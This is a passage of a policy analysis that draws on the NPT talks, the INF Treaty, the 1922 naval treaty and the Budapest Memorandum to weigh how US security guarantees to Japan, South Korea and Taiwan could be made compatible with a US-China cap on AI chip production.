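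The first American draft treaty, in August 1965, would have forbidden nuclear powers to transfer weapons into the "national control" of other states, which left room for a jointly owned fleet. The Soviet draft a month later would have denied those states any right "to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons". Read literally, it also threatened NATO's existing arrangements. Gromyko attacked McNamara's committee too, calling it a way to "camouflage" German access to nuclear weapons. A Russian account, *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), says that disagreements over control and transit stalled the talks for almost three years.

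Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, guessed in October 1965 that Moscow might drop its language against the existing arrangements if Washington gave up the fleet. He was right, and by June 1966 the Soviet ambassador was saying his government had no concern about those arrangements or about fuller consultation.

Rusk and Gromyko settled most of the rest in New York that September. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko insisted over dinner on 24 September that the treaty forbid transfers to alliances themselves, as well as to countries that might receive weapons through an alliance. William Foster, the chief American arms control negotiator, objected that naming alliances would "rub salt in the wound" for America's allies, according to the Soviet account in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear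 Weapons* (1966). The Americans proposed the phrase "to any recipient whatsoever", which covered alliances without naming them. Gromyko complained that this might stop a country from transferring weapons to itself, but the phrase stayed.

In both records, Gromyko also says that he would not raise consultation among allies, because the treaty should state only what it prohibited. According to notes of Rusk's guidance to American diplomats that October, in the National Security Archive (1966), Gromyko had "clearly dropped" any objection to a permanent committee.

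In the final text of Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear explosives of any kind, or control of them, "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. They also promise not to help non-nuclear states make or acquire such weapons. In Article II, non-nuclear states promise not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, make them, or seek help in making them. Washington and Moscow had agreed on both articles by December 1966. That month, NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group, with a permanent seat for West Germany.

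West Germany wanted to know what Moscow thought the words meant. American officials reduced its questions to four and wrote answers. On 28 April 1967 Foster gave both to his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin. The table compares the outcome with earlier Soviet positions.

| Arrangement | Earlier Soviet position | American reading shown to Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads owned by an alliance | Forbidden | Forbidden |
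| Allied planning and consultation | Attacked as a disguise for German access | Allowed, if no weapons or control change hands |
| US weapons on allied territory | A proposed UN resolution would have barred allies from taking part in their "emplacement" | Allowed, under US control |
| Allied aircraft and missiles able to carry US warheads | Drafts left this in doubt | Allowed, without the warheads |
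| A future European federation that includes Britain or France | Opposed | Allowed to inherit nuclear status |

The American paper added that the treaty would no longer apply once the allies had decided to go to war. Roshchin received it without comment, and Soviet speeches in the disarmament talks stopped mentioning NATO. US officials had sought this "silence, or non-contradiction", since neither a public Soviet endorsement of NATO's nuclear plans nor a public rejection would have helped the treaty.

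Moscow's silence let it sign without approving anything, but did not commit it to staying silent. A West German ambassador, Swidbert Schnippenkötter, called the ambiguity "a quite conscious dissent" between the two powers, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. In 2015, with relations at a low point, Russia accused NATO of violating both articles by training allied crews to use nuclear weapons. If Beijing accepted new guarantees by saying nothing about them, it too could object once that became useful.

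### One guarantee refused, another tolerated

Moscow blocked a guarantee that would have given West Germany part-ownership of nuclear weapons, then accepted a treaty that left American troops, American warheads and a new planning committee in place. The objection to a chip cap depends on a rival treating all stronger guarantees alike, but Moscow cared a great deal about which guarantee was on offer. It had also denounced the planning committee only months before accepting it, so Chinese protests against consultation between Washington and Seoul may not be final either.

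But Washington gave up little by making the concession. Most allies had doubts about the fleet, and the Americans had their own reasons to keep the bomb from West Germany. Rusk told Gromyko that this was a matter of "quite harsh and selfish American policy". Miller (2015) describes two scholarly explanations of the treaty. One is that the superpowers wanted to limit their allies' autonomy, and the other is that they wanted to keep the bomb from particular countries, chiefly West Germany and India. Under either explanation, Washington also wanted to restrain West Germany, so the Soviet veto explains less of the outcome than it first appears to. A chip cap, by contrast, would require Washington to compensate allies for giving up an industry the United States depends on, and Taiwan's preferred guarantee might be the one Beijing most opposed.

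West Germany, the US ally, also bore much of the burden of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A US briefing paper, the National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), reported that the Germans saw little benefit in the treaty. They were reluctant to give up access to nuclear weapons permanently while Moscow still opposed German reunification. Franz Josef Strauß, the finance minister, told the chancellor he would fight the treaty, and the governing coalition could not agree whether to sign. West Germany signed on 28 November 1969, after an election made Willy Brandt chancellor, and did not ratify until 1975.

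The Nonproliferation Treaty had been in force for five years when West Germany ratified it in 1975. It could begin without West Germany because it was meant to keep countries from acquiring weapons they did not yet have, and West Germany was not building a bomb in the meantime. A chip cap would need Taiwan from the first day because Taiwan already makes the chips.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived a serious crisis because both the US and Soviet governments valued it. Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, seven weeks after the signing, and the US Senate then delayed its approval until March 1969.

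### The missiles of 1979

In the second case, the guarantee became part of the bargain. In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. European leaders, especially West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt, feared that an American president would hesitate to respond with missiles based in the United States, because Moscow would then strike American cities.

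On 12 December 1979, NATO ministers decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983: 108 Pershing IIs and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. They also offered to negotiate limits on such missiles with Moscow, so the allies would get more protection if Moscow refused than if it agreed. The Pershing II was among the most threatening forms of protection for Moscow because it could reach the western Soviet Union from West Germany in about ten minutes. Soviet planners feared that it would destroy their command posts before they could react.

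Moscow first refused to talk unless NATO revoked the decision, then dropped that condition in 1980. Formal negotiations began in Geneva in November 1981. President Reagan proposed that neither side have any missiles of this kind, which meant that Moscow would scrap missiles it had already deployed and the United States would cancel a deployment it had not yet begun. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods, but neither government accepted it. The United States would have given up the Pershing IIs but kept some cruise missiles, and the Soviet Union would have cut its SS-20 launchers in Europe to 75.

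The planned deployment also strained the alliance. The Wilson Center links the rise of the European peace movement in the early 1980s to the collapse of détente and a growing fear of a "limited nuclear war" in Europe. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated, and the Dutch government kept postponing its decision on the missiles. On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament voted to go ahead with the deployment. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day, and in December the Soviet Union declined to set a date for resuming separate talks on long-range weapons.

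In January 1985 Gromyko agreed to new negotiations, although NATO was still adding missiles. The talks opened on 12 March, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. Gorbachev at first refused any agreement without limits on Reagan's planned missile defences, but he dropped that condition in February 1987. On 8 December 1987 the two leaders signed the INF Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country also let the other's inspectors watch the gates of a missile plant for 13 years, and a chip cap would need something similar at factories.

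### Deployment or Gorbachev

People who credit the deployment point out that Moscow had little reason to scrap the SS-20s while NATO had nothing comparable to give up. Soviet leaders had hoped that public protest would stop the American missiles. When it failed, they returned to the talks, having agreed to do so two months before Gorbachev took office. Gorbachev later compared the Pershing II to a pistol held to his country's head.

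Those who credit Gorbachev reply that his two predecessors faced the same missiles and offered nothing like the treaty he signed. Yuri Andropov responded to the first Pershings by moving more Soviet missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans and to leave British and French nuclear weapons out of the count. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in 1991 that this change in Soviet thinking explains the treaty better than Western strength does.

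Moscow agreed to return to the talks before Gorbachev took power, so the US missile deployment in Europe did not keep it away for good. But it offered generous terms only after he took over, so the deployment alone was probably not enough to secure them. Washington could put similar missiles in Japan, but it could not count on a Chinese leader having Gorbachev's priorities. A leader more like Andropov might respond by deploying missiles of his own and refusing a treaty.

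The INF case is also less reassuring for the chip-producing allies than for Washington. The treaty removed the Pershing IIs, so Moscow only had to tolerate the rest of the American commitment, including more than 300,000 troops and thousands of nuclear warheads for aircraft and artillery. The West Europeans could accept losing the new American missiles because the treaty also removed the SS-20s that had frightened them. If Washington gave up a guarantee to Taiwan to get China to sign a chip cap, Taiwan would lose the guarantee and some of its chip production, while the Chinese forces facing it would stay in place.

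The bargain took eight years, including 16 months when the two sides held no talks on these missiles. Under Epoch AI's optimistic projection, Huawei's annual output of computing power would grow more than tenfold in four years, half the time the bargain took.

### Where China's position differs

Moscow had its own reason to want the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, in a war that killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens, and keeping West Germany from getting nuclear weapons was a central aim of Soviet policy. The treaty served that aim and required little of the Soviet Union, which kept its arsenal and promised not to give other countries nuclear weapons, something it had no wish to do anyway. A chip cap, by contrast, would require China to limit one of its own strategic industries. The INF Treaty required more of Moscow, but it covered only one class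 of missile and left the Soviet Union with thousands of other nuclear weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union were also closer to equal in nuclear weapons than the United States and China are in AI computing power. The Soviet Union was catching up with the American arsenal when it signed the first treaty and had roughly matched it by 1979. In a discussion from ISSF, a forum for security scholars, the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that parity and mutual vulnerability forced the superpowers to accept the situation in Europe and try to stabilise it. China makes a small fraction of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement that stabilised the present situation would leave it far behind. A country with enough warheads to survive an attack and retaliate can tolerate a rival with more. Nobody knows whether having enough computing power would similarly make a rival's lead tolerable.

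The Soviet and Chinese cases differ most over territory. After the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1962, Moscow mainly wanted the West to accept the borders left by the Second World War. West Germany hoped to change those borders by reunifying, so an American guarantee that kept it cautious helped preserve them. China itself wants to change the map in East Asia, and an American guarantee to Taiwan would stand in its way. A closer parallel would be a treaty offered in 1961 together with a stronger American promise to defend West Berlin, which Khrushchev was then trying to force the Western powers to leave. No such offer was made, but he would have had much more reason to refuse it than the treaties Moscow later signed.

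The Soviet Union also had less to accept in Europe than China would over Taiwan. NATO had been storing American warheads on allied territory for more than a decade when Gromyko agreed to leave the subject out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Washington was asking him to tolerate an existing arrangement and one new committee. The United States has no defense treaty with Taiwan and no bases there, so a security guarantee would be a new commitment for Beijing to accept.

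These differences weaken the analogy much more for Taiwan than for Japan or South Korea. China does not claim Japan's main islands or South Korea, and both countries already have US defence treaties and host US troops. The Soviet record is some evidence that China would tolerate nuclear consultation or steady troop numbers in those countries, but almost none that it would accept a new US defence treaty with Taiwan.

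### What could take the place of German restraint

China would act as Moscow did in 1966 only if a chip cap gave it something it wanted about as much as Moscow wanted a West Germany without nuclear weapons. The most direct equivalent is US guarantees that keep Japan and South Korea non-nuclear, but China already has that benefit without limiting its chips.

A shared fear of other countries catching up might help bring China into a chip cap. In April 1963 US Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet ambassador that no nuclear power could want another state to become one, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 12, between Rusk and Dobrynin*. By late 1966 Rusk thought the Russians were worried for the first time about countries other than West Germany. Both superpowers were watching India, and Rusk spoke of states in the "seventh month of nuclear pregnancy".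 Washington and Beijing may also want to keep others from getting the most dangerous AI systems. But no third country is as close to matching them as India was to building a bomb, so the shared fear is weaker than it was in 1966. It is also harder for Beijing to admit, because China has presented itself as the defender of developing countries' access to AI.

Washington could also promise not to give Japan or Taiwan its most capable military AI, in a clause modelled on Article I. That would address Beijing's fear of Japanese rearmament. However, Rusk and Gromyko reached agreement by dealing only with physical weapons and leaving alliance politics aside. Inspectors could count chips as they count warheads, but one government can secretly send another a copy of an AI model. The allies would also lose technology they might want as part of their protection.

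The most promising substitute is a limit on the United States. Moscow feared what an American ally might do with nuclear weapons, but Beijing has more reason to fear what the United States might do with a large lead in AI. A cap with converging ceilings would shrink that lead, and no guarantee to Japan or South Korea would cancel the benefit. China would value the smaller lead at least as much as it values a non-nuclear Japan.

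An American promise to cap AI chips would be harder for China to believe. Gromyko could trust the American promise to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany partly because the United States would have done so without a treaty. American leaders have no comparable wish to hold back their own chip industry. Unless they came to fear an AI race for their own reasons, China would have to rely on inspectors and on its own ability to leave the cap and expand production.

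## Ways to make the two bargains compatible

Washington would have to strike one bargain with its allies and another with China, and the security guarantees it offers the allies could ruin the bargain with China. The table lists seven ways to reduce that risk. Its entries are judgements about whether the allies would still get enough, whether Beijing would object less, and whether the recipients could believe the promises.

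| Design | Enough for the allies? | Would Beijing object less? | Believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the form of the guarantee | Yes for Japan and South Korea, doubtful for Taiwan | Yes | Mostly, since troops and weapons are visible |
| Pay the allies in something other than defence | Partly | Yes, much less | If the payments come early |
| Pay China as well | Yes, unless China's payment is American military restraint | Yes | Chips more than restraint |
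| Separate the deals in time or law | Yes | A little | Only if nothing important is secret |
| Make guarantees depend on China's conduct | Yes, except that help could reach Taiwan too late | Yes, while it complies | Only with a clear trigger |
| Joint assurances that include China | No for Taiwan, a little for the others | Yes | Weakly |
| Reassure Beijing about Taiwan's status | Depends on the wording | Yes | With difficulty, since American policy changes |

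### Modest guarantees and other payments

The simplest approach is to keep the guarantees small and defensive. The United States could hold its forces in South Korea at 28,500, repeat that its treaty with Japan covers the Senkakus, and sell Taiwan sea mines, air defences and short-range anti-ship missiles. It could also try to limit the guarantees to replacing the protection that the cap removes.

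The easiest way to follow that rule is to choose a cap that does less to lower the chance that the United States would fight for Taiwan. Suppose a cap that moved production to American plants would lower that chance by 10 percentage points, but one that cut every country's output in proportion would lower it by only 2. With the proportional cap, Washington would have to restore only 2 points instead of 10, and China would have to tolerate a much smaller guarantee.

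The allies might ask why they should give up chip sales for promises they already have. A restated promise is worth most to an ally that has begun to doubt it, and the German Marshall Fund's article on the delayed arms package finds that the delay has raised such doubts among American allies across the region. Japan and South Korea could reasonably accept firmer versions of their existing guarantees, especially if these came with visible forces. The United States has promised Taiwan less, and Beijing would object even to purely defensive arms for the island.

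Payments in money, market access or computing power would give Beijing almost nothing to object to. They might also cost less than the fall in production suggests, because a cap would raise the price of the chips it allowed. If a Korean memory maker's output fell from 100 units to 60 while the price rose from $1 to $1.50, its revenue would fall only from $100 to $90. Governments could direct the gain from higher prices to TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung by giving production quotas to the factories instead of the chip designers. They could also promise each ally a fixed share of the permitted chips, and Belfield treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive in all four institutions he proposes. But money cannot stop an invasion, and Taipei has learned from its January trade agreement that benefits promised for later can depend on further American decisions. Such payments would work best to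 reduce the security guarantee, with a large part delivered before production falls.

### Paying China, and the naval treaty of 1922

In return for joining, China could be offered a rising production ceiling, relief from export controls, or limits on American forces near its coast. A better ceiling or a supply of finished chips would not directly weaken anyone's defences, but limits on American forces might, because US allies rely on those forces. The clearest precedent for limiting them as part of a trade is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for a freeze on American and British bases.

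After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, so American planners had to consider a war against both fleets. On 12 November 1921 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries stop building battleships for ten years and scrap many of those they had.

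The treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited the total weight of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could have 175,000 each. The same ratio among the first three applied to aircraft carriers.

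Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage, or 367,500 tons. American codebreakers then read a telegram of 28 November in which Tokyo allowed its delegates, as a last resort, to accept 60% if the Pacific fortifications stayed as they were. Hughes therefore knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept and held out for it. The negotiators of a chip cap would be very unlikely to know the least China would accept.

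The freeze on fortifications became Article XIX. The United States agreed not to build new bases, expand repair yards or strengthen coastal defences in the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, though Hawaii was exempt. Britain accepted the same limits in Hong Kong, and Japan accepted them on its outlying islands, including Taiwan, which it then ruled. A fleet needs repair yards near the fighting, so the freeze made an American attack on Japan much harder. In return, Japan gave up 52,500 tons, equal to one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed.

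The alliance between Britain and Japan ended as part of the same settlement. A Four-Power Treaty with the United States and France, signed on 13 December 1921, replaced it. The four countries promised to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult if a dispute arose. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) says the Americans reasoned that better relations in the Far East would make war less likely and so make it possible to limit arms. It adds that Britain sympathised, provided that nothing offended its "close ally, Japan". Many Japanese were still offended by the loss of the alliance.

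So a country may accept a smaller share if it gets security in another form, and China might accept a lower chip ceiling in return for limits on American forces. But in the 1922 naval treaty, the United States gave up the chance to fortify islands it ruled itself, while today it would give up some of its protection of the allies whose consent it was trying to win. The naval limits also came with the end of an alliance, a precedent China would like far more than Japan would, whereas a chip cap would come with stronger alliances.

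The bargain lasted about 14 years. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had supported it because he thought the richer United States would build an even larger lead without it. His opponents, later known as the Fleet Faction, believed that Japan could not defend itself with 60% of the US limit, and they gained influence over the following decade. Chinese officials could have a similar argument over whether their chip industry would do better with a cap or without one. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and both the ship limits and the base freeze expired at the end of 1936. When Japan attacked the Philippines and Guam in December 1941, both were still poorly defended, though Congress might not have paid for stronger defences anyway.

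A modern version of Article XIX could cover missiles. In September 2025, Beijing protested when the US Army took its Typhon launcher to Japan for an exercise. Typhon's Tomahawk missiles could reach deep into China. Washington could promise not to base the system in Japan permanently if China stopped adding missiles that can reach Japan. Tokyo would give up a possible reinforcement but keep all its present protection. Both sides would find the deal hard to check because mobile launchers are easy to hide and quick to move.

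### Keeping the deals apart

Washington could instead sign the cap and the guarantees months apart, in texts that do not mention each other. Beijing could then accept the cap without appearing to approve the guarantees, much as Moscow stayed silent about NATO's nuclear planning.

The end of the Cuban missile crisis shows how far two governments can go in keeping part of a bargain secret. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, but insisted that the promise stay secret and outside the public settlement. The missiles left the next spring, and most NATO governments did not learn of the promise for years. A chip cap could not rely on so much secrecy, because the allies' governments would have to explain to voters and chip companies what they had received in return.

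Beijing would probably link the guarantees to the cap even if the texts did not. It would know that the allies had bargained over their consent, and it could compare the dates of the two deals. It also drew its own conclusions about the 1996 US-Japan declaration. China would have a financial reason to insist on the link as well, because it could not ask for compensation for the guarantees if it agreed that they had nothing to do with the cap.

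Legal separation could also make the bargain less stable, because the guarantees would remain in force if the cap collapsed. The Reagan administration's separate promises to Beijing and Taipei in 1982 settled the immediate dispute over arms sales, but China and the United States have argued ever since about what the promises meant. Separate texts are useful for questions of status, such as Taiwan's letters to an inspectorate, but they would not hide the purpose of a large new guarantee.

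### Guarantees that depend on what China does

The United States could also openly tie its guarantees to China's conduct, keeping them modest while China stayed within the cap and did not use force, and enlarging them if China exceeded the cap or used force. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund has proposed a promise of this kind for Taiwan. Washington would tell Beijing that it would not support the island's independence or restore the old defence treaty "as long as China refrains from using force" (Taipei Times, 2023).

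Under this design, China could keep the guarantees small by complying. The allies would be insured against one of the worst outcomes of a cap, in which China leaves and expands production while their own plants run below capacity. Japan and South Korea could accept that, because they already have treaties to protect them in the meantime. For Taiwan, a guarantee that grew only after an attack could come too late. A blockade might stop ships and aircraft from delivering weapons, so the island would need the weapons beforehand.

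The trigger would be hard to set. Suppose China's ceiling is 13 million H100-equivalents a year and inspectors can estimate its output to within 5%, or 650,000. A trigger at 13.2 million would sometimes punish China when it had complied, while one at 14.5 million would let it exceed the limit by more than a tenth without penalty. Negotiators would also have to choose who decides whether the trigger has been met. Requiring China's consent would make the trigger useless, but if Washington decided alone, Beijing would have to trust an American count.

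China would also want the condition to work in the other direction, so that the new guarantees lapsed if the United States left the cap. China would then no longer fear facing stronger alliances without a cap. But the allies would lose protection because Washington had broken its word. A compromise could let the additional deployments lapse while keeping the 1953 and 1960 treaties in force.

### Promises that include China

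Washington and Beijing could also jointly promise the allies' security. The Budapest Memorandum is the obvious warning. The United States, Britain and Russia signed it with Ukraine on 5 December 1994, after Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic coercion against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. American officials insisted that the English text say "assurances" instead of "guarantees", which might have implied a duty to fight. China did not sign, but it separately said it would not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine.

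Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and refused to join the consultations that Ukraine requested. It launched a full invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions and weapons but did not fight, which the memorandum did not require. Russia was the country most likely to attack Ukraine and also one of those that had promised its safety, and the memorandum set no penalty for breaking that promise.

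A joint assurance for Taiwan would have both flaws. It would also be almost impossible to draft, because Beijing refuses to rule out force and regards the island as a domestic matter. Taiwan would at least be able to raise its chip output again if China broke its word, as long as the plants survived. Ukraine had sent away its last warheads by mid-1996 and could not get them back.

A narrower promise might still be worth having. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992, even after they fought in Kargil in 1999. Members of a chip cap could promise not to bomb or sabotage any plant on the inspectors' list. The list would name factories instead of countries, so it would avoid the question of Taiwan's status. The promise would protect the plants but not the people around them, so Taipei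 would not accept it as the main benefit of joining.

### Reassurance about Taiwan's status

The United States could also try to reassure Beijing that US support for Taiwan is not meant to lead to permanent separation. Glaser, Weiss and Christensen (2023), in *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence*, argue that this would help prevent a war. They borrow an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which the threat "one more step and I shoot" can stop an intruder only if he believes he will not be shot for standing still. Similarly, if Chinese leaders think the United States will help Taiwan separate permanently whatever China does, they have less reason to refrain from using force.

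The authors also want the United States and Taiwan to strengthen their defences. They think stronger defences make assurances more necessary, because greater power makes threats easier to believe and promises of restraint harder to believe. Washington should say that it opposes unilateral changes by either side and would accept any peaceful settlement that Taiwan's people agreed to. It should not restore a formal alliance or describe Taiwan as a strategic asset. Taiwan's governing party could suspend the clause in its 1991 charter that calls for a Republic of Taiwan. China should reduce its military operations near the island and promise not to attack as long as Taiwan does not seek formal independence.

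Beijing has weakened its own assurances about Taiwan. In 1993 it said that after unification Taiwan could run its own political, military and financial affairs, and that China would not station troops or officials there. It dropped the promise of self-government from its 2000 white paper and the promise about troops and officials from the 2022 version.

In *Scared Strait* (2024), Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher agree that deterrence needs both threats and assurances but deny that China and Taiwan are in a security dilemma. They argue that Beijing wants to control the island and is not simply afraid of losing it. In the full exchange, *How Should America Deter China From Attacking Taiwan?* (2024), they add that decades of engagement did not soften China's position, and that assurances become concessions if Beijing gives none in return. Bonnie Glaser and her co-authors reply that a country that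 wants to change the status quo can also attack out of fear. They also argue that Japan, South Korea and the Philippines will be more willing to host American forces if Beijing, rather than Washington or Taipei, appears to be causing trouble.

According to the German Marshall Fund, Trump said in May 2026 that he was "not looking to have somebody go independent", which moved towards Beijing's preferred wording. By September Xi was asking for more. That fits the critics' warning, but it is only a limited test of what Bonnie Glaser and her co-authors propose. They want reassurance to come with stronger defences, and Trump made the remark while delaying arms for Taiwan.

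The argument that a treaty with Taiwan would make war more likely is useful for a chip cap because it rules out the guarantee that would harm China most. If the argument is right, Washington has a good reason to refuse a treaty whether or not China would join the cap. But Washington would still have to compensate Taiwan for lost chip sales. A promise to Beijing not to restore the alliance might make the island safer, but Taiwan's leaders would find it hard to present that as compensation.

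### The grand bargain

Charles Glaser, a political scientist then at George Washington University, went much further in *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (2015), proposing that the United States end its commitment to defend Taiwan. In return, China would peacefully settle its disputes in the South and East China Seas and officially accept a long-term American military role in East Asia, including the alliances with Japan and South Korea.

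He argued that Taiwan was the dispute most likely to cause a large war between the two powers, and a main reason for Chinese distrust and for their naval competition. Whether China made concessions would also reveal its aims. If it refused to settle disputes over small islands even in exchange for an end to American protection of Taiwan, it probably wanted to push the United States out of the region. Washington could reassure Japan by sending more forces and deepening joint planning, and China would find these steps less threatening once they no longer affected Taiwan.

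He also suggested carrying out the bargain in stages, so that Washington could return to its old policy if China broke its side. For example, the United States might end arms sales to Taiwan while China stopped using force to advance its maritime claims. But he warned that partial steps could be dangerous, because Taipei might declare independence while still expecting American help, and Beijing might conclude that none would come. He considered the choice a close call, but his 2025 book, *Retrench, Defend, Compete*, again calls for ending the commitment, according to the MIT Security Studies Program.

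The Diplomat's *The Myth of a US-China Grand Bargain* (2015) objects that the plan treats Asia as a matter for two great powers, even though Japan and South Korea had already resented talk of such an arrangement. It also doubts that political promises would stop military competition, because countries plan their forces over decades. The National Interest's *The Impossible Price of a U.S.-China Grand Bargain* argues that abandoning a democracy would damage American credibility in Seoul, Canberra and Manila. It says Charles Glaser considered only credibility in Tokyo, the easier case, and that the bargain would work only if China had no larger regional ambitions.

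A more basic problem with using the grand bargain to get a chip cap is that it would give China what it most wants by abandoning Taiwan, which has the factories the cap depends on most. Taiwan's government would have no reason to limit production for a country that had just withdrawn its protection. If Beijing later took the island, most of the American side's chip allowance would depend on factories under Chinese control or in ruins.

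One part of the plan could help a cap without that risk. China could state that the existing US treaties with Japan and South Korea are compatible with the agreement, which would make it harder for China to object to them later and would not harm Taiwan.

### What calms Beijing can make the payment worth less

These designs share a difficulty. Allies value a guarantee because it makes American help more likely or more effective, and China may dislike it for the same reason. If Washington reassures Beijing, it may have to offer the ally more, which may alarm Beijing again.

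Suppose each unit of guarantee does China 0.8 units of harm, as in the earlier model, and a reassurance removes 2 units of that harm. If the reassurance also makes the guarantee worth 1 unit less to the ally, Washington must add 1 unit of guarantee to compensate. That does China 0.8 units of harm, so China still gains 1.2 units. But if the reassurance makes the guarantee worth 3 units less, replacing those units does China 2.4 units of harm, which leaves China 0.4 units worse off than with no reassurance.

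South Korea is probably in the easier position. It mainly wants protection from North Korea, so it would lose little from a promise that its missile defence radar will not look into China. The three noes showed that Beijing values such limits, but this time the two governments would need to agree on the wording.

Japan could accept a statement that new American forces there are meant to defend Japanese territory. It would be more reluctant to promise that those forces would never help defend Taiwan, because a Chinese victory in Taiwan would bring Chinese forces much closer to Japan's southern islands.

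Taiwan has the least room for compromise, because it wants to raise the chance that a Chinese attempt to take the island would fail, and Beijing wants to lower it. Reassuring Beijing about flags, official titles or formal independence can still help, because most people in Taiwan are not asking for immediate independence. But a guarantee that made the island much harder to conquer would harm China's interests as Beijing defines them, however it was worded.

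### Limits in Washington

Some of these promises would need congressional approval. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. In 1922 the Senate approved the naval limits by 74 votes to 1, but it approved the Four-Power Treaty by only 67 to 27, after adding a statement that the treaty contained no commitment to use armed force and no alliance. A chip cap would probably face more opposition than the naval treaty did. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own agreement would give up the American lead in AI.

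A president could avoid a Senate vote by signing an executive agreement, but the next president could drop it. Even a treaty may not last. Carter ended the US defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him. The allies might therefore trust weapons already delivered and limits that Congress has placed on the president more than either kind of agreement. For example, the defence law that Trump signed in December 2025 restricts spending on cutting US troops in South Korea below 28,500.

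The Taiwan Relations Act limits what a president can offer Beijing. It requires the president and Congress to decide on arms sales "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". A promise to sell fewer weapons in return for a Chinese chip limit would conflict with that, although a president could claim Taiwan's needs had fallen. Charles Glaser accepts that his plan would require Congress to repeal the act. The Six Assurances, which include a statement that the US has not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales, are a weaker constraint because Congress never made them law, but setting them aside would still cause a political fight.

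Even verbally reassuring China about Taiwan would take political discipline. APARC's opinion article *This Is What America Is Getting Wrong About China and Taiwan* says the White House would have to discourage members of Congress from visiting Taiwan and threaten to veto provocative bills. It expects a backlash in Washington and Taipei. The Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* recommends that the United States eventually rule out fighting for Taiwan, but warns that an abrupt change would cause severe alarm at home and among allies. Beijing could reasonably wonder whether any president could keep such promises for long.

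### One possible package

The package below combines the more promising designs. It uses converging ceilings, which would bring both sides to the same limit of 13 million H100-equivalents a year. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would make proportional cuts.

| Party | What it receives | Limit meant to reassure the other side |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 28,500 US troops and nuclear consultation for as long as the cap lasts, and production quotas for its memory makers | No more THAAD batteries, and radars kept in short-range mode |
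| Japan | Restated cover for the Senkakus, short-range anti-ship missiles and a fixed share of the permitted chips | No permanent base for Typhon while China adds no missiles that can reach Japan |
| Taiwan | Its present share of production, money paid in advance and about $3 billion of defensive arms a year | No defence treaty, no American bases and no arms above that amount |
| China | A rising ceiling, finished American chips in quarterly deliveries, and a statement that Washington would accept any peaceful settlement Taiwan's people agreed to | Inspectors in its plants, and no attacks on listed chip factories |

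The figure for Taiwan comes from spreading the $11 billion package of December 2025 and the delayed $14 billion package over eight years. Taipei could treat it as a minimum and Beijing as a maximum. To stay closer to the Six Assurances, Washington would announce the figure itself instead of negotiating it with China.

All the limits would start on the same day, and each year's arms and chip deliveries would follow an inspection. If China left the cap, its chip deliveries would stop and the limits on American forces and arms would end. If the United States left, China could produce as much as it liked and the new deployments in Japan would lapse, but the old treaties would remain.

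For South Korea and Japan, this is fairly close to what each side might accept. Its weakest point is the arms schedule for Taiwan. Taipei would be cutting chip production in return for a promise of eight years of punctual deliveries from a government that has recently used arms sales as leverage. Congress could make the promise more believable by writing the schedule into law and paying for some of the arms in advance. But Beijing would probably object more to a law committing the United States to arm Taiwan for eight years than to the same sales decided one at a time. Without such a law, Taiwan might refuse to limit its chip production.
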